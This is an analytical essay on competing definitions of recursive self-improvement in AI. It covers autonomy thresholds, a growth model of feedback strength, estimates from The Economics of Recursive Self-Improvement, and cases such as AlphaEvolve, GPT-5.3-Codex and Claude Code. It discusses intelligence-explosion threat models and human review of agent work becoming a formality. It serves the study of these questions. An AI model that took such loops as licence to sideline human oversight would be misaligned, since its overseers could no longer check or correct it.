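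There are also technical reasons to keep people involved. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on pretraining frontier models, points out that a developer cannot repeat a full-length run to compare two recipes. The developer wants a model that later training can improve a great deal, but that quality is too diffuse for any score to measure reliably. *No Second Run* treats the whole pretraining project, including its researchers, as the system that improves. On that view, removing the researchers would remove part of the "self" in recursive self-improvement.

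*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly argues that autonomous RSI can still depend on human infrastructure and resources, but that anyone who claims it must specify how much human involvement remains and where. The location matters because a person who chooses the next model's reinforcement-learning tasks has a great deal of influence over what it learns, while a person who maintains the cooling system has none.

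Toner's "needed" is another way to fix the view, though it requires a standard of performance. She points to milestones by Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. At "adequacy", an AI system could still do research without any people, even if the research was less valuable. At "parity", AI alone is as good at research as people alone. At "supremacy", AI alone outperforms people and AI working together.

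Cotra writes that she "wouldn't be totally shocked" to learn that AI had already passed adequacy. If adequacy were enough for RSI, agents that make small improvements to small models might already qualify. Anthropic and Socher mean more than that, and parity fits their descriptions better. So the autonomy definition needs to require a level of performance as well as the absence of people, but its supporters seldom say what level.

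Approval can also become a formality. Suppose the engineer receives 200 changes a day and merges them all after a glance. Her company would still fall in the first row of the survey's axis, because a person reviewed each change, but her review would make no difference to what gets merged. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, which gives any company in its position a reason to speed it up. Even careful review misses bugs. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its engineers and caused earlier incidents on claude.ai. The tool would have missed the rest, so replacing the engineers with it would not be safe either.

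The definition still works if it counts a reviewer only when her review affects what happens, but that can be hard to determine. If she rejects one change in a thousand, the agent may be very good or she may not be reading. A company could plant known faults among the changes and record how many its reviewers catch. That record would be better evidence of how much review affects the loop than a policy requiring human approval.

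### Did the companies change the definition?

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post on the website of the software firm Excelon Development, Heusser (2026) accuses AI companies of subtly redefining RSI. He reads Yudkowsky's 2002 paper as using the term for an AI that trains itself and gets better and better. Now, he says, people use it for an AI that gathers data, sets the variables and runs the training of a new model. He calls this equivocation, "a very fancy lie", because the public hears the first meaning while the companies can defend the second.

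The early texts don't support Heusser's account of the original meaning. Good's machine designed other machines, so building a successor is the older idea. Building a successor was also an accepted sense of the term well before coding agents. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes machines that "self-improve by building even better machines" and says that AI research calls this recursive self-improvement. Heusser's summary of Yudkowsky also leaves out the recursive part. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reads Yudkowsky as requiring that the system get better at improving, not just at its tasks. An AI that trained itself to write better poems every year would fit Heusser's summary but not meet that requirement.

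Toner's "classic definition" fits earlier accounts better, though not perfectly. Good called the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", which is close to saying that no humans are needed. Schmidhuber wanted to eliminate human effort. But Yudkowsky tracked the programmers' share of the work and the recursion on separate scales, so in his account a system could begin to improve recursively while people were still contributing.

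Researchers have certainly loosened their use of the term since then, as much as companies have. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) cites a 2013 paper called *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* notes that researchers working on software agents now apply the term to loops that improve prompts, tools or memory without changing the model. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites papers that use it for stock-trading agents, video understanding and recommendation systems.

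Heusser's accusation therefore fits some companies better than others. Anthropic's definition is at least as strict as the early ones, and the company says it hasn't met that standard. OpenAI has reported "early signs" of RSI under a looser description, but it published that description with the claim. Equivocation in Heusser's sense requires keeping the second meaning secret. His complaint would be stronger against a startup that advertises RSI without defining it.

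## The view that gains must compound

Suppose agents at an AI company wrote all the training code, chose every experiment and approved every result, but each new model was a smaller improvement than the one before. This would be RSI under the autonomy definition but not under the compounding definition, which requires each gain to make the next one larger or faster. A process can also meet the compounding definition while an engineer still reads every change to the data filter, if the resulting better model helps her find the next improvement sooner and that improvement speeds up the search for a third.

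*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates three claims that people often conflate: that AI can assist research, that improvements in AI can strengthen that assistance, and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Evidence for the first claim, including growing AI participation in research, doesn't establish the other two. Anthropic's 80% figure supports only the first, because it would be the same whether each Claude model had made the next one easier to improve, harder to improve, or neither.

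The idea has gone by several names. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It also quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who contrasts a "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI designs its own successor, with "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". Clark has used both definitions, since he also co-wrote the Anthropic essay that reserves the term for the maximalist version.

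### A compiler that compiles itself

Yudkowsky explained in 2008 how a system can work on itself and still improve very little. His example came from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

An optimising compiler translates programs into faster machine code. If it is written in the language it translates, it can compile itself. The new copy runs faster but applies the same rules, so when it compiles the same source code again, it produces the same output, and the gains stop after one round.

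Yudkowsky noticed an exception. Some compilers run out of time before they have tried every available optimisation, and a faster copy would get through more of them. In his hypothetical example, the first round makes the compiler 20% faster than the original. The second round raises the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, but the total never passes 25% because each gain is a fifth of the one before. The loop is recursive in every round, but all the rounds together make the compiler only slightly faster than the first round does.

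His other example was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb to solve problems, such as designing a fleet for a war game, at which it became champion. It also had rules for inventing new rules, and it could apply these to themselves. EURISKO went further than the compiler because it could change its own method of improvement. But its changes didn't lead to enough further changes, and its progress stalled even with Lenat helping to prune its rules.

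The follow-up post *Sustained Strong Recursion* makes a similar point with money. A man buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500. His income can continue indefinitely, but it doesn't grow. If he reinvested each payment at the same 5%, he would have about $16,300 after ten years. A faster data filter is like the spent payments if the company uses the savings to train the same model more cheaply, and like the reinvested payments if the savings pay for more research.

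A popular version of the compounding view asks whether the improver itself has improved. Zhang and colleagues use this test to separate weak from strong RSI, on a scale from *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Weak RSI raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while strong RSI improves the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level. EURISKO is a difficult case for the test because a system can improve its own method a little each round and still slow down, so the size of the improvement matters too.

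Most small loops that researchers have built level off. Zhang and colleagues cite Self-Refine, in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, which stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often perform worse after revising their reasoning. Training successive models on text from earlier ones can also narrow the range of what they write, a problem known as model collapse, so a loop can even make models worse.

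In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) had a coding agent revise its own fixes for 55 real software problems over four rounds. The gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed fell from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools show the same decline, so the pattern may have nothing to do with AI.

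Part of the slowdown on the benchmark also comes from the scoring, since a score cannot exceed 100% and each gain leaves less room for the next. The agent's model stayed the same throughout, whereas the dispute over training code concerns loops in which each round produces a new model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that an agent with a fixed model might postpone the slowdown by rewriting its own tools and tests, which would let it reach changes it couldn't reach before. They describe an experiment to check this but have not run it.

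### A simple model of the loop

A small growth model shows how strong the feedback must be. It is an illustration with invented numbers, adapted from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}, \qquad R = N A^{\gamma}$$

Here $A$ is AI capability and $\dot{A}$ is the amount it gains per year, so $\dot{A}/A$ is its growth rate. $R$ is the research input. $N$ is the part of that input from outside the loop, mainly people and chips, and grows at rate $n$. AI multiplies this outside input by $A^{\gamma}$, so $\gamma$ measures how much more research a better AI makes possible.

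The exponent $\lambda$ is the return to more research input. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work. Copies of one AI model may duplicate even more. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents from one model family on their 55 problems, most of the agents failed on the same 23. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly progress gets harder as people use up the easier ideas.

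A 1% rise in capability therefore has two effects on the growth rate. It raises the rate by about $\lambda\gamma$ percent, because more research gets done, and it lowers the rate by about $\beta$ percent, because the remaining problems are harder. The ratio of the two is the feedback strength, $f$. If $f$ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate $g$, at which the rise in outside input exactly makes up for the difference:

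$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{\beta - \lambda\gamma} = \frac{\lambda n}{\beta} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - f}, \qquad f = \frac{\lambda\gamma}{\beta}$$

The term $\lambda n/\beta$ is the growth rate without any feedback, and $1/(1-f)$ is the number of times faster the loop makes it.

Suppose outside input grows by 40% a year, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1. If AI contributes nothing to research, $\gamma$ is 0 and capability grows by 20% a year. If $\gamma$ is 1, doubling capability doubles the research input. In that case $f$ is 0.5, and feedback doubles the growth in capability to 40% a year.

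Now suppose the company keeps its people and chips but adds no more, while its AI keeps getting better and helping more. Growth still falls from 40% to 20% within five years and to 10% after fifteen, because each improvement adds less to research than to the difficulty of the next one. Without feedback, growth would start at 20% and fall on the same schedule.

| Feedback strength $f$ | Steady growth compared with no feedback | If outside input stops growing |
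|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | Growth fades |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times as fast | Growth fades |
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast | Growth fades |
| 0.9 | 10 times as fast | Growth fades |
| 1 | No steady rate, since growth keeps speeding up | Growth continues at a constant rate |
| Above 1 | No steady rate, since growth keeps speeding up | Growth keeps speeding up |

Yudkowsky's compiler fits the second row. Each round's gain is one-fifth of the previous round's, and the speed levels off at 1.25 times the original.

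So a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, or even that there is a loop. In this model, the pace would also double if the company doubled the rate at which it added people and chips. A one-off improvement can look similar for a while. If a new tool quadrupled research input once and then never got better, growth would double at first and then drift back to 20%.

The model also qualifies a 2008 prediction by Yudkowsky. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he expected that a process capable of developing other processes, once turned on itself, would either flatline or "FOOM", his word for an explosion. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. With outside input fixed, the model gives the same result, since only $f = 1$ exactly gives steady growth. But AI companies have been adding people and chips, and as long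 as they continue, every value of $f$ below 1 gives steady progress. The process could then go on for years without flatlining or exploding.

### How strong is strong enough?

The phrase "makes the next gain larger or faster" has no stated baseline. If the baseline is a world in which AI gave no help, any positive $f$ is enough. The engineer's filter might then count because it led to an agent that was slightly quicker at writing the next filter, and the compounding definition would be hardly stricter than the broad one.

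The stricter version requires the loop to sustain itself, which means $f$ must be at least 1. This threshold is natural because the loop's behaviour changes only there. But by this standard, a company with $f$ at 0.9 would not have reached RSI, even though it would progress ten times as fast as it would without feedback.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) avoids the problem by using "RSI" for loops of every strength, including those in which "the gains quickly fizzle out", and reserving "intelligence explosion" for the most extreme. This is probably the best vocabulary for researchers. But someone who asks whether RSI has begun usually wants to know whether progress is about to run away, which depends on $f$ regardless of the term used.

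The threshold at 1 also explains why this view differs from the autonomy definition. In the model, an explosion follows only if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty, whereas Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers the case where AI does all the research and $A$ measures how efficiently it runs. Doubling $A$ then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can support, so $\gamma$ is 1, and growth explodes only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Growth can therefore fade even under full automation. A loop that still includes people can in principle pass the threshold, although people who cannot work any faster will tend to hold $\gamma$ down.

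### An attempt to put numbers on it

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate the feedback strength from existing data. They avoid using RSI as a technical term because people define it so differently, as two of them explain in a note for METR (2026). They ask instead whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI is enough to speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This is the case in which $f$ is greater than 1.

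Their model starts from Jones's equation too, but it separates two things that the illustration combines. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level. Capability measures what the finished model can do, and it depends on both algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used in training. The loop runs from better algorithms to more capable models, and from those models to the discovery of still better algorithms. Its strength is the product of three quantities:

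- **The return to research** is $\lambda/\beta$ in the illustration. The authors take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year and assume that research input did the same, which gives a value of 1.
- **The response of capability to better algorithms** comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. The authors estimate it at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
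- **The response of research to capability** is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The authors say they have "almost no evidence" for this one.

They cannot measure the third quantity, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the product to exceed 1. Each ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

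The paper then makes a rough check. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI gave engineers any uplift. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported producing four times as much with Claude. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. In the illustration, $f$ would be a little under 0.6. For $f$ to reach 1, the uplift over the same 16 points would have had to be roughly twelvefold.

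Cunningham and colleagues consider fourfold "very likely to be an overestimate". The figure also describes human labour, and research needs computing power too, so total research effort will have risen by less. If the true figure were twofold, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, $f$ would be below 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is "not currently strong enough" to keep progress accelerating by itself, but is probably getting stronger.

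The conclusion seems reasonable as a best guess, but it is an average over a period when the feedback was probably rising. The figure of nine percent per point since early 2025 could average almost nothing for the first few points and much more for the last few. The paper cites OpenAI's statement that coding agents' share of its research computing grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that the agents have become much more useful to the company. The threshold depends on the effect of the next point, which an average cannot show.

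### What can interrupt the loop

The illustration keeps $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ constant, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the feedback to change as AI improves. They think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of training than with others. Suppose half the computing power in a training run goes to work that agents can make more efficient, and half to work that they can't. Even if agents cut the first half to nothing, the run would only become twice as efficient. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. A company in the middle of a growth spurt might well believe that the loop had begun to sustain itself.

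Some parts of training also have limited room for improvement. A kernel that uses a chip at 50% of its potential can at most double its speed. Experiments by METR suggest that agents use up the easy gains quickly. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but performance roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Returns diminished much more slowly when people were paid to do the same work.

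A shortage of computing power could also slow the loop. An agent that thinks of a hundred experiments in an hour still needs chips to run them. Some algorithmic improvements work well only in larger training runs, so discovering them wouldn't help a company that had stopped adding chips. Data could become scarce too, although AI may help produce it.

The loop that Altman described, in which AI's earnings pay for more computing power, works in the other direction. The illustration treats chips as an outside input, but if AI earns the money for them, part of that input belongs inside the loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that feedback through the economy adds to feedback through research, so the total can exceed 1 even when feedback through research alone does not. They leave economic feedback out of their calculation, partly because they expect such loops to be slower.

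The time the loop takes also limits growth. In the equations, every gain helps research immediately, but the engineer's filter helps only after the company has trained and deployed a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this delay the generation time. It shows that growth can rise towards infinity by a fixed date, as some models predict, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, but this would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the generation time.

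A self-sustaining loop can also matter less than people expect. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broader abilities that most of the economy needs. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broader ones, because it is much easier to check whether a training run got faster than whether a business plan was wise. This would be RSI under the compounding definition, although most people might see little of it outside software and mathematics.

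### Can anyone measure it in time?

The main objection to this definition is that nobody can tell whether a process meets it until late, and even then only roughly. A count of merged code is available every month, but estimating $f$ requires figures for research input, algorithmic progress and capability over several models. By the time those figures exist, the feedback may have changed.

The margin of error is also wide, and published estimates of algorithmic progress put $f$ on both sides of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year, but they list other estimates. One study estimates a 2.5-fold yearly gain for pretraining at the largest scale, and another estimates a tenfold yearly gain for the whole process of making a model. With the fourfold uplift and everything else unchanged, the first would put $f$ at just under 0.5 and the second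 at about 1.2. The higher value of $f$ may be misleading, since research input may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. The answer largely determines whether adding many AI researchers would speed up progress or leave them waiting for chips. The paper fits two versions of its model to the data, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

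The calculation of the return to research assumes that algorithmic progress grows at a steady rate. The researchers who made it don't expect that to hold if feedback becomes strong, so the method becomes less reliable as $f$ approaches 1, the threshold it is meant to detect. Errors in $f$ also matter more near that threshold. Mistaking 0.5 for 0.4 changes the predicted speed-up from 2 times to 1.7, while mistaking 0.9 for 0.8 changes it from 10 times to 5.

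Supporters can reply that $f$ is important even if it is hard to measure. The share of code that AI writes could reach 100% while $f$ stayed at 0.3, and the last human reviewer could leave without changing $f$ much. Neither fact would show whether a self-sustaining acceleration was about to begin. Cunningham and colleagues call estimating and tracking the strength of the loop "arguably the most important empirical exercise" for judging whether one will occur. METR's note adds that the evidence for the various bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

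The reply is right about an explosion, but it is less convincing as a defence of the definition. A term is a poor warning if nobody can confidently apply it until the process is well under way. The compounding view is more useful for regularly asking whether gains are compounding than for declaring that recursive self-improvement began on a particular date.

Companies could also greatly improve the estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish, including the computing power used to train models since 2024, the number of researchers and engineers, and the share of the research budget spent on running AI agents. The best evidence would come from an expensive experiment that randomly assigned different amounts of labour and computing power to research teams and compared their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with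 twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

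## The view that it depends on what the code is for

Estimating feedback strength takes data from several generations of models, but finding out what a particular piece of AI-written code does is much quicker. In one afternoon, the engineer's coding agent might build a page where customers pay their bills and then rewrite part of the training loop. It uses the same weights and tools for both jobs, and both add to the company's share of AI-written code. But the billing page doesn't affect the next model, while the training loop helps determine that model's weights, or at least how long training takes.

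Under the purpose test, AI-written code counts toward RSI only if its function is to improve a later model's ability to do AI research, or to improve the process that builds that model. If agents wrote every line of a company's website but none of its training software, the company would have no RSI by this test, however high its share of AI-written code.

Hardly anyone states the rule outright. Business Standard came closest in June 2026, when it commented on Anthropic's productivity figures that what matters is "what the code is actually being used for". It wrote that a feedback loop exists once AI-written code becomes part of the systems that train, evaluate or improve future models, though it did not offer this as a definition. In September 2026, Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, sorted AI contributions by whether they improve the system that runs a model, a model in training or the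 research process. It also required that improvements feed back into the ability to make more of them, which is closer to the compounding definition.

The test is mostly implicit in other definitions. Any definition that refers to AI helping with AI development already excludes code for billing pages. The purpose test makes that exclusion explicit, and it is stricter about indirect help than the broad definition.

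### Doing, improving and improving the improving

In *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (1992), the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart drew a similar distinction between kinds of work. He called an organisation's core business, which includes developing, making and selling products, its A activity. B activity improves how the organisation does A, and C activity improves how it does B.

The Doug Engelbart Institute's *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* illustrates the levels with a product team. The team's own work is A, an initiative to help its members work together better is B, and designing a better way to run such initiatives is C. A company that runs the initiative like any other project ends up with a better team, but one with an active C group also gets quicker at the next initiative.

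Engelbart wrote that an investment in A gives a one-off boost, an investment in B raises the rate at which A improves, and an investment in C raises the rate at which that rate can increase. In its simplest form, an organisation's performance after $t$ years is

$$P(t) = P_0 + bt + \tfrac{1}{2}ct^2$$

Here $P_0$ is its performance at the start, $b$ is the yearly improvement and $c$ is how much that improvement grows each year. Investing in A raises $P_0$, investing in B raises $b$, and investing in C raises $c$.

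In an invented example, an organisation starts at 100 and improves by 10 points a year, reaching 110 after one year and 200 after ten. A one-off boost of 10 points would raise those figures to 120 and 210. Raising the yearly improvement from 10 points to 12 would instead give 112 and 220. Raising $c$ from 0 to 2 would give only 111 after one year, but 300 after ten. So a company that judges its coding agents by this year's output may undervalue the work that matters most later.

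Engelbart described investments in B and C as "single and double compounding", but they compound only when B and C activities also use their own results, a feedback he called bootstrapping. For example, a team that builds better design tools can use them to design its next tools.

AI companies fit this scheme in an unusual way. Training a model is product development, so it is A activity. But the company's engineers can then use the model to speed up training, which is B, and to find better ways of looking for speedups, which is C. Most manufacturers' products can't do this. The connection to RSI is also fairly old, since the prologue to Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate includes an essay by Hanson called *Engelbart as UberTool?*

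Turing Post describes a recent change at OpenAI that comes close to C activity. Engineers there write kernels with Triton, a programming tool that handles many chip details automatically. Models now write kernels well enough that some of Triton's automatic decisions limit them. A related tool, Gluon, gives more direct control to its users, who are increasingly models. An agent that writes a faster kernel in Gluon is doing B activity. Changing the tool so that agents can find speedups they would otherwise miss is C activity, although in this case people decided to make the change.

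### Sorting the code

The table applies the purpose test to the main kinds of code at an AI company. An optimiser is the rule in the training loop that sets how much each weight changes.

| Kind of code | Changes the successor's weights? | Changes its ability to do AI research? | Changes the speed or cost of development? | Passes the purpose test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as a billing page | No | No | No | No |
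| Serving | No, if it only serves users | No | If it also generates attempts for reinforcement learning | Sometimes |
| Data pipelines | Yes | Depends on the data | Often | Usually |
| Training loop and optimiser | Yes | Often, through a more capable model | Yes | Yes |
| Low-level routines (kernels) | Little, if they do the same arithmetic | Not directly | Yes | Yes, as a better process |
| Reinforcement-learning environments and graders | Yes | Yes, if the tasks teach relevant skills | Sometimes | Depends on the tasks |
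| Evaluations | Only through the choices they inform | Only through the same choices | Yes, by showing which experiments to drop | Yes, if they guide development |
| The agent's own harness | No | Yes, once the successor runs in it | Yes, if developers use the agent | Depends on the use |

On this view, some training code doesn't count as recursive self-improvement, and some other code does. An evaluation doesn't produce weights, but it counts if developers use it to choose between two training methods. An environment that teaches a model to write better poems changes the weights but doesn't count, because it improves neither the model's ability to do AI research nor the process that builds models. A less strict version could count everything that changes the successor, but it would be close to the broad definition.

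Kernels qualify because of the second half of the rule. Turing Post points out that faster code can save time and money without changing a model's learned parameters.

The kinds of code also differ in how easily a computer can check them. A program can confirm that a new kernel gives the right answers and time how long it takes. It is much harder to tell whether a new mix of training data will produce a model that is better at research. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Axios that games, mathematics and coding are special because "you can validate" what a system proposes, as Business Standard reports. Agents may therefore contribute more reliably to code that makes development cheaper than to code that determines what the successor learns.

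### Two repairs at Anthropic

The test separates Anthropic's 800 API fixes from its repair of the crashing training jobs. The API fixes cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer who oversaw them estimated that they would have taken a person four years. They made the service more reliable for customers, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they changed how the company trains models.

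The training repair passes the test, because training cannot finish if the jobs keep crashing. Claude tested one setting at a time to find the debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix.

The API fixes look far more impressive by volume, and AI probably also changed the outcome more, since Anthropic presents them as work that people wouldn't otherwise have done. The training repair took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. If engineers would have found the same flag, Claude's contribution to any model that depended on those jobs was to avoid a delay of a few days at most. The purpose test identifies which contributions to count, but a contribution that passes may still be small, so its size has to be measured separately.

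### Fifty-two times faster, on a small model

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

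Anthropic warns against taking the 52-fold speedup to mean that a 52-day training run could be cut to one day, because the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. For instance, code that does one calculation at a time might run many times faster once it does them in batches, but a company's production code usually does this already.

The comparison between models is more informative, since every model gets the same task. Anthropic says to rely on this comparison and the one with a skilled human. Even then, going from 3 to 52 doesn't mean Claude became 17 times better at research. The later model may have found one large saving that the earlier one missed, and Anthropic set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

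The test also shows why code's purpose differs from its content. The code Claude writes in it is technically training code, but it is used to measure Claude, not to train the next Claude. If nobody uses the optimised code or the score to develop a model, the code does not count as recursive self-improvement on this view. It is still good evidence of a skill that would count if Claude used it on the company's real training software.

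### AlphaEvolve and the one per cent

The gains can be much smaller on production code. For example, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that uses the company's Gemini models to propose programs. Automatic evaluators run and score each program. The system stores the results and includes promising programs in later prompts for the models to build on. People define the problem and decide how to score the answers.

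AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which sped up an important kernel in Gemini by 23% and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. If the kernel ran 1.23 times as fast, the time it needed fell by about 19%, so it must have taken up roughly 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that. Alexander Novikov, a researcher on the project, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces where a speedup will have as much impact as possible, so the 1% came from a carefully chosen target.

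AlphaEvolve is a clear case under the purpose test. Google DeepMind says that the agent improved the training of the models it runs on, so Gemini helped produce a kernel that shortens the training of a later Gemini. The agent also cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which is B activity in Engelbart's sense. But shorter training will make the next Gemini better at finding kernels only if Google uses the saved time or money to make a more capable model.

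Several of AlphaEvolve's other achievements don't count as recursive self-improvement on this view. It improved on the best known result for an old geometrical problem by finding an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. In a later update, Google's Pushmeet Kohli also listed better error correction in DNA sequencing, more accurate disaster predictions and help with customers' supply chains. The agent works in much the same way on all of these problems, so the amount of code it has written is a poor measure of how much it has helped Gemini.

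### What GPT-5.3-Codex did for itself

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presents the coding model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". The team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment, and diagnose test results and evaluations. OpenAI's examples cover several kinds of work:

- **Training.** Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run. It also tracked patterns during training and proposed fixes. This passes the purpose test.
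- **The harness.** Engineers used Codex to optimise and adapt the harness for the new model. This passes too, as far as OpenAI's researchers then used the agent in their own work.
- **Serving.** Codex found out why the system was reusing too little of its earlier computation, and during the launch it adjusted the number of chips as traffic rose. Neither job passes unless the same software also helps with training.
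- **User research.** Codex wrote simple text-matching rules to estimate how often users had to clarify their requests, and ran them over the logs of an early test. This might pass if the findings shaped the next round of training, but OpenAI doesn't say that they did.

"Creating itself" is accurate for only part of the list, because adjusting chips to handle a traffic surge helps people use a model that already exists. Futurism's *Creation Myth* answered "Not quite" to the suggestion that this was recursive self-improvement, and pointed to OpenAI's milder statement that Codex had accelerated its own development. That statement is probably right, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much later or worse the model would have been without Codex's help.

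The launch announcement is compatible with the model's safety documentation. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement". The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, quotes the threshold for High as the equivalent of a performant mid-career research engineer. A system can do useful work on its successor without being able to replace an engineer, so its work can meet the purpose test, which concerns what the work is for, even if the system falls below OpenAI's capability threshold.

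### Claude Code, written with Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is the best-known example of an agent that works on its own harness. Zero Shot Press, citing an interview in Fortune, reports that the tool's creator, Boris Cherny, submitted 22 sets of changes one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. It also reports that AI wrote about 90% of Claude Code's own code. These figures are second-hand, and Anthropic's essay has no separate figure for the tool.

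These figures don't support Zero Shot Press' claim that each fix speeds up the next. A change that lets the agent run tests more reliably could well speed up later work, but a new colour scheme or login page would not. So the purpose test has to apply to individual changes within Claude Code, just as it does within Anthropic's code as a whole.

The name "Claude" adds to the confusion because it can mean either the model or the applications people use. Zero Shot Press also reports that Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, told a conference in February 2026 that Claude was writing its own code. That is mostly a claim about product development if "Claude" means the applications, but it sounds like a claim about how the weights were produced if it means the model. A listener could easily take evidence for one claim as evidence for the other.

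Changes to the harness can matter even though they leave the weights unchanged. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation. It can reuse the script in later rounds to check changes it couldn't check before. In their model, the weights still limit how much the agent can gain from such tools. They cite a 2026 experiment by Xue and Yang that fits this idea. Letting an AI model design its own improvement process worked better than fixed procedures when the model was strong, but worse when it was of medium strength.

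Whether a better harness counts depends on how people use the agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a memory system called Brain that records what an agent tried and what worked. Business Standard reports early results of 25% more correct answers on familiar tasks. But if the agent only answers customers' questions, this improvement doesn't help anyone build a model. The Darwin Gödel Machines, from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, are closer to counting because they are coding agents that alter their own code and get steadily better at it, and programming is a large part of AI research. Claude Code lies between these cases, since Anthropic sells it to customers and Anthropic's researchers also use it to develop models.

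### One piece of code, several purposes

Code often has more than one use. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning work to the computers in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Those computers run much more than AI training, so how much of the gain goes to future models depends on which jobs were waiting for free machines. Even if training used a fifth of Google's computing, it might not receive a fifth of the gain. It would receive all of it if no other jobs were waiting, and none if it already had all the computing it needed.

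Supporters of the purpose test can reply by asking what the successor would have been like without the code. For the data-centre rule, they would need to find out which jobs would not have run. The same question applies to code whose purpose changes. Suppose Anthropic turned some of its 800 API repairs into reinforcement-learning tasks, each with the original bug and a test for the fix. The repairs would start to affect a successor months after Claude wrote them, and they would count from the day the company used them in training, because RSI is a process and what matters about code is its role in that process.

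Revenue makes the purpose test harder to apply. A reliable API brings in more money for chips, and with fewer chips the next model might be worse. So the API fixes could count under the question about the successor even if Anthropic never used them in training. The billing page would count even more easily, since the company can't spend money it fails to collect. If these count, the purpose test excludes almost nothing that a profitable AI company does.

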